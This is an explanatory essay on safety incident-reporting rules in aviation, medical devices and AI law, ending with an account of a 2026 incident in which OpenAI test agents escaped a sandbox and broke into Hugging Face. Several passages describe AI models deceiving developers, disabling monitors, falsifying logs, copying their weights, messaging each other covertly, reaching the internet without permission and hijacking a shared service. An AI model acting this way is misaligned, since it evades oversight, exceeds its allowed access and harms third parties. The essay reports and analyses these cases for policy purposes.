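Reynard wrote that more than 70% of the reports in the program's first 19 years involved human error, and that most reporters were frank about their own mistakes. People who want similar systems for AI, such as Shrishak (2023), hope to reproduce this candor, so the incentives behind it matter for AI as well.

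Part of the explanation is self-interest, which a simple example with invented numbers can show. Suppose a pilot has strayed into restricted airspace and would face a 60-day suspension if the FAA took action. The pilot thinks there is a 10% chance that the FAA will find out on its own. The expected cost of staying silent is

0.10 × 60 = 6 days of suspension.

If the pilot qualifies for the waiver, a prompt report to NASA reduces that to zero. Now suppose the report had to go to a regulator that the pilot didn't trust, and the pilot saw a 20% chance that officials would break their promise and use it. Filing would then have an expected cost of

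0.20 × 60 = 12 days,

and silence would be the better choice. This is roughly the position that pilots believed they were in under the FAA's own program in 1975. NASA's involvement made the promise believable.

The waiver's value to a pilot also depends on the chance of being caught. If the FAA had almost no way to discover a violation, a pilot would risk almost nothing by staying silent, and the waiver would be worth very little. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, pointed out that controllers can see what an aircraft is doing without a report from its pilot. The waiver is therefore most valuable for mistakes that somebody else may have noticed.

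When only the reporter knows about a mistake, confidentiality removes one reason to keep quiet, but the reporter still needs a reason to report it. Accascina mentions both the limited immunity and the hope of preventing a worse incident as motives. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. In his time, NASA returned each reporter's strip with a letter of thanks, the latest *CALLBACK* and two blank forms, and encouraged its analysts to add a short personal note.

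## Mandatory reports of malfunctions and close calls in aviation and medical devices

Reporting to NASA's confidential system is voluntary, but the law requires people to report some events even when nobody was hurt. Aviation rules mostly list these events, so a pilot or an airline doesn't first have to decide how dangerous an event was. The US rule for medical devices has no such list, and whether a malfunction must be reported depends instead on what would happen if it occurred again.

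### The American list

Under 49 CFR 830, a US airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures somebody or substantially damages the aircraft. It must also give immediate notice of certain incidents, even if they harm nobody. The list in the current text, eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, includes a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, a pilot too ill to fly, the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays, and a landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway.

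Suppose an airliner lands at night on an empty taxiway and the passengers never notice. If the rule covered "dangerous landings," the airline could argue that this one wasn't dangerous because nothing was in the way. Because the list includes taxiway landings, the airline only has to check whether the plane landed on a taxiway. Two people can agree on that even if they disagree about how risky the landing was. The danger of all such landings was judged in advance, when the list was written.

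The regulation also defines an "incident" broadly, as an occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operations." But the duty to notify covers only the listed incidents, so operators don't have to apply that vague test.

Applying the list still requires some judgment. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that can issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The operator must report an advisory only if obeying it was "necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision," which two airlines could easily interpret differently. A list can also omit kinds of failure that its writers did not foresee.

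The operator's first notice must identify the aircraft and describe what happened "so far as is known," but need not explain the cause. The operator must also preserve the flight recorders and other records for investigators. A written report is due within 10 days of an accident, but after a listed incident it is required only if the NTSB asks for one. Reporting a harmless event may therefore take the airline little more than a phone call.

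### When the manufacturer decides first

Aircraft manufacturers report to the FAA under another regulation, 14 CFR 21.3, which also lists reportable events. These include the complete loss of more than one hydraulic system and the failure of more than one instrument showing attitude, airspeed or altitude (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). But the rule, as quoted by ARSA (2023), a trade group for aircraft repair stations, requires a company to report a failure in its product that "it determines has resulted in" a listed event. The company has 24 hours from that determination to report.

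Suppose a plane loses two of its four hydraulic systems, and a valve is the suspected cause. The valve's maker must report once it has determined that the valve caused the loss. If it determines that poor maintenance was the cause, it doesn't have to report. The list of reportable events is specific, but the rule requires a high degree of certainty about the cause, and the company with the most to lose decides when that certainty exists. Drug companies don't have this discretion over spontaneous reports.

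FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* describes a process in the same order, in which a company investigates an event, determines whether it needs to be reported, and, if so, reports it. The rule also covers defects in products already released that the company determines could lead to a listed event. The FAA also receives service difficulty reports, which its *Order 8010.2A* (2024) describes as covering failures that "endangered or could endanger" an aircraft. Airlines and repair stations file many of these, so the agency doesn't depend on manufacturers alone.

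### The European system

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for accident investigation, defines a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate a "high probability of an accident." Under the annex, a serious incident differs from an accident only in its result. Applying this definition takes judgment, so the annex lists examples, such as a near collision that required an evasive maneuver and a takeoff from a closed runway.

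European law uses the same definition to decide which events need a formal investigation, but it requires reports of many less serious ones. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers occurrences that may represent a significant risk to aviation safety and fall into certain categories, from structural defects to problems with fuel or baggage handling. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, refers to a separate 2015 regulation for the detailed list. Companies must report these occurrences, and so must individual pilots, controllers, mechanics, designers and ground staff.

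A worker who drives a baggage loader into a parked airliner and damages its skin has 72 hours to tell the employer. The employer then has up to 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer's analysis finds an actual or potential safety risk, its preliminary results are due within 30 days of the worker's report and its final results, in principle, within three months of it. The authority can demand further action if the employer's response is inadequate.

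Each report in the databases must also include a risk classification, which the authority reviews. The common European scheme scores an event by the kind of accident it could have become and by how many safeguards remained to prevent that accident. A near miss with no injuries can therefore receive a higher score than a minor accident. As with suspected side effects of drugs, events are graded after they are reported.

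Because the regulation requires people to report their own mistakes, it also protects them. Authorities may not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only from a report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of what they reported. Neither protection covers willful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk. According to the preamble, people who deliberately fail to report an event they were involved in should lose their protection if a colleague reports it. A mechanic who has made a mistake is therefore usually safer reporting it than staying silent. Every organization must also set up a voluntary system to collect reports of hazards that are not on the mandatory list.

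### "If the malfunction were to recur"

Manufacturers of medical devices in the US must report to the FDA when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Under 21 CFR 803, they must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Of the rules described so far, this one comes closest to covering any kind of harmless warning sign, including one that nobody had thought to list.

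FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) explains how the agency interprets the test. Suppose a nurse sets an infusion pump to deliver morphine into a patient's vein, and it starts running at ten times the chosen rate. The nurse notices within seconds and disconnects it, and the patient is fine.

The manufacturer first asks whether the pump malfunctioned, meaning that it failed to meet its specifications or to perform as intended. It clearly did. The company doesn't have to estimate how likely the fault is to happen again, because the FDA presumes that a malfunction that has occurred once will recur. It then asks what a recurrence could do. A tenfold overdose of morphine can stop a patient's breathing, and next time the nurse may be in another room. The company must therefore report the malfunction within 30 days of when any of its employees learned of it.

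The presumption makes a large difference to the result. Let r be the chance that the fault occurs in any one use of the pump, and h the chance that it then causes a death or serious injury. The risk per use is

r × h.

If r is 1 in 100,000 and h is 20%, the risk is 2 in a million, which a company might call negligible. The FDA's test sets r to 1, so the result is simply h, which is 20%. This is sensible after a single event, when nobody has good data on r and the manufacturer has an interest in a low estimate. Engineers and doctors can often judge h from what the device did.

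The word "likely" could still lead a manufacturer that read only the regulation to set the bar too high, as many of the surveyed pediatricians did with "reasonable suspicion." The FDA treats a malfunction as reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is "not remote," a far lower bar than "likely" ordinarily implies.

Small changes to the facts can change the answer:

| Event, with no harm to the patient | Report due? | Reason |
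|---|---|---|
| The pump runs ten times too fast | Yes | A recurrence could kill |
| The pump stops while delivering a drug that keeps the patient's blood pressure up | Yes | A recurrence could kill |
| The pump's carrying strap breaks while it is in storage | Probably not | The chance of serious injury is remote |
| The nurse sets the wrong rate on a pump that works properly | No | The cause was solely user error |

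The last case shows a weakness in the rule. A tenfold overdose is equally dangerous to the patient whether the pump or the nurse caused it. The FDA says that user errors often reflect problems with a device's design or labeling, and it wants reports of errors that cause a death or serious injury. But if the nurse catches the mistake in time, no report is due, even though a confusing screen may have caused it. The company also has to investigate the cause before it can tell whether this exception applies.

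A company may decide against reporting if a qualified person, such as a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that a recurrence would be unlikely to cause serious harm. It must keep the reasoning on file, where FDA inspectors can read it. Without this record, a decision not to report would leave no trace. As with drugs, a report is not necessarily an admission that the product was at fault.

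Once a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the FDA presumes that it could do so again, and the company must report each recurrence. The presumption ends after two years without another death or serious injury from the same malfunction, or sooner if valid data show that the danger is remote and the FDA grants an exemption. This limit keeps companies from reporting a well-understood fault indefinitely. Importers follow the same test but, according to the eCFR, send their malfunction reports to the manufacturer.

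### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a landing plane.

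There had been many warnings. The NTSB's preliminary report in March 2025 counted 15,214 events between October 2021 and December 2024 in which a helicopter and a commercial plane came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) gives an average of 390 a month for the same period, which is consistent with that count (15,210 over 39 months).

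Most of these events probably weren't near misses, though Flying called them that. Controllers at the airport routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of planes by sight, and a plane almost a mile away may pose no danger. But in 85 of the events, about one in 180, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Such events happened roughly twice a month.

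Several organizations held part of the evidence:

| Data | What they showed near the airport | Who had them |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA's automated risk system | 390 close-proximity events a month | The FAA, but not PSA |
| Radar data on the helicopter routes | 348 encounters within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025 | The FAA, which had not used them to track such encounters, but not PSA |
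| Resolution advisories picked up by ground receivers | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles | An industry data-sharing program, which did not actively monitor them |
| Reports from airline pilots | About 18 a year describing close calls with helicopters | The airlines and the data-sharing program, with limited FAA access |

The Army did not take part in the data-sharing program or collect flight data from its helicopters. Its brigade safety manager told investigators that nobody had filed an internal report of a near collision. Some helicopter crews may not have known about their close calls, because if only the airliner has a collision avoidance system, only its pilots receive the alert. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been triggering alerts in airliners.

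The mandatory list would not have filled this gap. Aircraft operated by the armed forces are exempt from it. The airlines' collision avoidance system also gives no resolution advisories to a descending plane below 900 feet, because it would produce too many false alarms there. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, so an airliner could have narrowly missed a helicopter at the same spot without triggering the list's item on resolution advisories.

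The FAA had a system designed to find risky events by objective criteria. It generated 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that time. The system selected events without human judgment, but according to Homendy, the reviewers then relied on subjective judgment and looked mostly at whether anyone had broken a rule. They could therefore dismiss a close pass because the pilots had permission to avoid each other by sight.

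Controllers in the airport's tower had identified the danger. In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided close to the site of the 2025 collision. A working group then proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. Its members recalled that senior managers never explained why the route wasn't changed. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger areas on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used such "hotspots" for ground movements.

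The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists among the causes the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations. The report lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* also says that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyze them sufficiently or act in time.

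The danger was easier to see after the crash than before it. An official who knew of 15,000 close passes and no collisions might have taken them as proof that the arrangement worked. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close," so nobody could easily compare Washington with other airports and see that it was unusual. But this doesn't excuse the handling of the controllers' proposals, in which they had identified the dangerous stretch of the route and suggested a remedy years before the crash.

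Too many warnings were also a problem in the tower. An automated alarm tells controllers when two aircraft may be converging, and it was audible during 18 of their transmissions in the half hour before the crash. According to research Homendy cites, an estimated 81% to 87% of these alarms are a nuisance, and controllers may respond poorly to a real one after hearing so many. The alarm sounds the same however serious the conflict is. On the night of the accident, the controller took about six seconds to respond to it, partly because he was finishing an exchange with another helicopter.

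The NTSB recommended alarms that reflect the severity of a conflict. It also asked the FAA to define a close-proximity encounter objectively, publish a database of these encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved in a near collision. The definition would give reviewers a description to check, much as the list of serious incidents does for airlines. None of these measures guarantees that officials will act on what they find. The FAA closed the dangerous section of Route 4 about six weeks after the collision and issued an interim rule with further restrictions in January 2026, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

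### The 737 MAX after its first crash

The FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that even a numerical estimate of a danger may not be enough to decide what to do about it. On October 29, 2018, a nearly new MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had led flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The same thing had happened on a flight of that plane the day before, but the crew regained control and landed safely. Their maintenance log entry left out important details, including that they had switched off the automatic trim system to stop the nose from dropping.

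In November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, while Boeing worked on new software. In early December the agency's analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of roughly 45 years. The FAA let the planes keep flying, and the estimate became public a year later at a congressional hearing.

Fifteen crashes in 45 years is one every three years. At that average rate, the expected number in the six months or so that a fix might take would be

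0.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.17,

which corresponds to about a 15% chance of at least one crash. The risk at the time should have been lower on these assumptions, because the estimate covered a future fleet of about 4,800 planes and only a few hundred were in service. An official could therefore have considered a short delay tolerable. But the calculation rested largely on a single accident and on assumptions about how well pilots would cope, so the true risk might have been several times higher. Grounding the fleet for a few months would have been expensive, but the FAA could have reversed it if the fear had proved unfounded.

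On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so.

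## What AI incident laws require today

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents. In one respect these laws resemble the rules for approved medicines more than those for aviation. A company often has to report before it is sure what happened or why, but usually only after someone has been hurt or something has been damaged. The main exception is when an AI model deceives its own developer.

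Of the three state laws, only California's is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amendment replacing its text in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois gives large developers another year to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

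### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The states apply their reporting rules to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Any company that has trained one, or started to, must report a "critical safety incident." The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognizes four kinds:

| Kind of incident | What else the law requires |
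|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or unauthorized changes or copying | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk that materializes | Resulting harm |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | No harm, but evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk |

Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (the text of the amendment) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat the list almost word for word.

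A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people, but that figure predates the amendment.

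These definitions treat injuries and property damage differently. If a developer loses control of a model and one person breaks a finger as a result, the developer must report it, because the laws set no minimum for a bodily injury. If the model instead destroys $900 million worth of equipment and nobody is hurt, the loss-of-control category does not apply, and the catastrophic-risk category probably doesn't either, because the damage is below $1 billion. The developer could then have no duty to report the incident, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

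### Deception against the developer

The deception category is the only reporting trigger in the three laws that is based on a model's behavior. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" on its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place. Each part of this definition excludes some alarming behavior.

None of the laws defines "deceptive techniques". A model that switches off a monitor and says so in its report has not deceived anyone. A model that wrongly reports that a safety check passed is a harder case, because the words "to subvert" suggest that the deception must serve a purpose, and that purpose may not be clear from a log. The model could have misread the result, or a bug could have produced the false statement. A developer that favored such an explanation could conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report. This wording therefore brings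 back much of the uncertainty about causes that a trigger based on behavior is supposed to avoid.

This category covers only models that deceive their developer and evade the developer's own controls. It does not cover a model that hides its actions from a customer or evades a customer's security software.

The law also excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." Without that exclusion, developers would have to consider reporting the results of every test in which they try to get a model to deceive them, and the state could receive as many uninformative reports as the FDA's cancer office did. But the exclusion would not obviously apply if a model deceived its developer during a test of hacking skill, because that test is designed to elicit hacking, not deception.

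Finally, the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." Catastrophic risk is defined as above, with the threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't specify how large an increase is material, or what baseline to measure it from. If an episode suggested that the yearly chance of such a disaster had risen from one in a million to one in 10,000, the risk would be a hundred times higher but still small. The word "demonstrates" seems to require more than a suspicion that the risk has grown. The developer is the first to judge whether it has.

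Here is how the definition would probably apply to some invented cases, in none of which anyone is hurt:

| What the model does | Report due? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off the developer's monitor and says so | No | No deception |
| Conceals from a customer that it deleted the customer's files | No | It did not deceive the developer |
| Lies to the developer in a test of whether it will lie | No | The test was designed to elicit the lie |
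| Falsifies a log to hide that it used extra computing time on a routine task | Probably not | Little sign of a catastrophic risk |
| Falsifies a log to hide that it copied its own weights to an outside server | Probably | The copy is outside the developer's control, which plausibly increases catastrophic risk |

The state laws probably don't require a report in either the first case or the fourth, though the first may worry a safety engineer more because in that case the model disabled a safeguard.

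### How sure the developer must be

The state laws differ most in when the reporting period starts. California requires a report within 15 days of "discovering" the incident but doesn't define "discovering". Illinois requires one within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours, counted either from that point or from a determination that an incident has occurred.

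Suppose that in 2027 a frontier model running equipment in a warehouse stops obeying its operators, and a worker breaks an arm. By March 3, the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that it lost control of the model and that this caused the injury. It confirms both on March 20.

| State | Report due | If the period starts only at confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | March 6 | Not an option |
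| New York | March 6 | March 23 |
| California | March 18 | April 4 |

The later dates depend on readings that favor the developer. New York's "or" could mean that a report is due at whichever point comes first. That reading would make more sense, because otherwise a company with a reasonable belief could wait until its investigation ended. The question doesn't arise in Illinois, where the law leaves out the determination. In California, a developer might argue that it had only suspected an incident on March 3 and did not discover one until March 20.

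Reasonable belief is a stricter standard than the suspicion that drug safety rules require, but it doesn't require proof. The definition includes the cause of the injury, so the standard applies to the cause too. In the warehouse example, the developer can't wait for its engineers to prove that the model, and not a faulty motor, injured the worker. The standard is more awkward to apply to deception, because the developer must reasonably believe that the model's conduct demonstrates an increased risk.

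In all three states, a developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This shorter deadline does not change which events count as critical safety incidents, so a dangerous malfunction that has not yet hurt anyone still counts only if it meets the deception test.

The first report can be brief. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short, plain description. The developer may amend it later. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the state agencies are required to review only the reports that developers send.

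Large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. In New York and Illinois, the maximum rises to $3 million for later violations. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but they aren't named in the penalty provisions.

### How the definitions narrowed

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws covered many more events that had harmed nobody. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the California bill as it stood in July 2025:

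| Kind of incident | July 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it caused death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception outside an evaluation | Always reportable | Reportable only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk |

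The change matters most for stolen weights. Under the July bill, a developer would have had 15 days to report a theft. Under the final law, it must report only if the theft leads to an injury. That injury might happen months later in another country, and Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer may never learn of it. The final law is broader in one respect, because it lowered the number of casualties that counts as catastrophic from more than 100 to more than 50.

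The same committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists these changes among several that legislators made "to address opposition concerns." According to its summary, the changes narrowed some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm." Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final votes. They wanted more time to investigate and at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. The law requires only a short statement that the company can amend, which weakens the concern about missing facts. The concern is stronger for deception, where a company must explain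 why the event qualifies and may need weeks of experiments to find out. Anthropic supported the bill and argued that it would formalize what Anthropic and many other frontier developers already did.

New York made a larger change. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version, required developers to report four kinds of event even if nobody had been harmed:

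- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft, unauthorized access or "escape" involving a model's weights
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model

Under the original law, each incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, but the model didn't have to deceive anyone. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. If a model had openly disabled its developer's controls and begun copying its weights, the original law would probably have required a report within 72 hours. The amended law would require a report only if someone was injured or the model used deception. The amendment also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

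New York could broaden its rules again without a new law, because the amendment authorizes the state office in charge to consider additional reporting requirements. California has less room to do so. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but not the definition of a critical safety incident, though the legislature could still change that definition. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, after its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI asked that the law "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

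### What employees can report

California and Illinois protect some employees who raise concerns before any incident has occurred. A developer may not punish these employees for going to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

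Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only to believe "in good faith" that the information indicates such a danger or violation. This standard is even lower than reasonable cause, because the belief must be honest but need not rest on grounds that would persuade a sensible outsider. An engineer with a strong but poorly documented worry could therefore use the internal process while looking for better evidence. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing.

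If an engineer sees a model openly switch off its monitoring during an internal project, the company has no duty to report it, but the engineer may be free to tell the attorney general. The state would then learn of the event only if the engineer chose to report it.

This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary programmer who noticed the same event might not qualify. The July 2025 bill covered employees generally, as well as contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Other California employees can still use the state's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of legal violations and may not help with a danger that breaks no rule. The business groups instead complained that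 researchers could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger."

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

### Summaries of risks from internal use

Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. All three states require large developers to send the authorities a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, normally every three months, even if no incident has occurred.

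Officials could learn from these summaries about warning signs that fall short of a critical safety incident. Large developers must publish safety frameworks that cover the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. But the laws don't require a summary to list individual events, so a developer could describe its overall conclusions and leave out the unusual behavior that led to them. The summaries also arrive on a schedule, so officials might not learn of an event early in a quarter until almost three months later.

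The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use. Under the final law, the state receives only summaries and keeps them confidential. The business groups worried that even these summaries could expose sensitive information to criminals or foreign adversaries if the state failed to protect them.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses and for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

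- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The rule applies only once harm has occurred, but it does not require proof that the AI system caused it. A provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and within 10 days. For disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause.

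The words "directly or indirectly" broaden the rule. If a doctor relies on an AI system's misreading of a scan and gives a harmful treatment, the doctor's decision does not automatically break the causal link between the misreading and the harm. But if someone corrects the misreading in time, the system has not caused a serious incident, even if the same error could kill the next patient. The US rule on medical device malfunctions would often require a report in that situation.

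Article 73 will probably have little practical effect for some time. In June 2026 the EU approved changes that simplify the Act, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) report. The changes postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

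The rules for general-purpose models already apply. Article 55 requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to report relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay. The EU presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026.

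A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet this duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. The deadlines run from when a developer learns that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
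| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The developer must report an event if it has established that its model led to it, or suspects with reasonable likelihood that it did. It then updates the authorities at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

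The cybersecurity category comes closest to a European rule that requires reports based on a model's behavior. It would cover a model copying its weights to an outside server, even if the model had not deceived anyone. But the Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a developer could argue that it has no legal duty to report a breach unless the breach also causes one of the harms the Act lists.

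The code also asks developers to include patterns from their monitoring that may be connected with the incident, such as data on near misses. Industry representatives had asked the drafters to drop near misses from the code. The final text keeps this provision, but it applies only once a serious incident has occurred, when the data can help explain that incident but comes too late to prevent it. If a model nearly disabled a power grid several times, the developer would normally have to report those episodes only after it did disable the grid.

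### Reports filed so far

Very little is public about the reports companies have made. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish anonymized totals until 2027. New York's first annual report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

Developers don't have to report most warning signs, so once California publishes its totals, they could be low even if developers saw many. For example, SB 53 didn't cover the breach of Hugging Face, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will influence AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

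European officials have received at least one serious incident report, which OpenAI filed even though the AI Act may not have required it, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article from a training company. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the European Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

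### The rules compared

| Rule | Kind of event | Certainty required | Longest deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Harm, or deception of the developer that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk | The developer has "discovered" the incident | 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |
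| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU Article 73 | Harm, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Causal link or its reasonable likelihood | 15 days | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or later |
| EU code of practice | Harm, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Established or reasonably suspected causal link | 15 days | Voluntary; the legal duty behind it is in force |

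## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident under different thresholds

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had noticed agents getting around restrictions in May, June and early July. California law did not require OpenAI to report any of these warning signs, and a state official later said the law did not cover the break-in either. The dates are now public, so we can work out when a report would have been due under other thresholds.

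### Warning signs from May to July

The agents that broke in were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can develop working attacks on software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could obtain software through a shared internal service. Most of the dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26:

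| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Began leaving each other messages on the shared service | No recorded response |
| About May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
| June 27 | Set off an alert inside the research network | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| July 5 | Had taken control of the shared service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
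| July 7–8 | Reached the internet again | Resumed its hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 19 | Set off another alert | Began stopping the test the same day |
| July 20–21 | | Linked its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and then the public |

The messages began during training, when an agent could not get a file it needed and left a note asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own. On May 26 some agents wrote files to Hugging Face from accounts that were not theirs, although OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July break-in. OpenAI's report doesn't say whom the internal team told about what it had seen.

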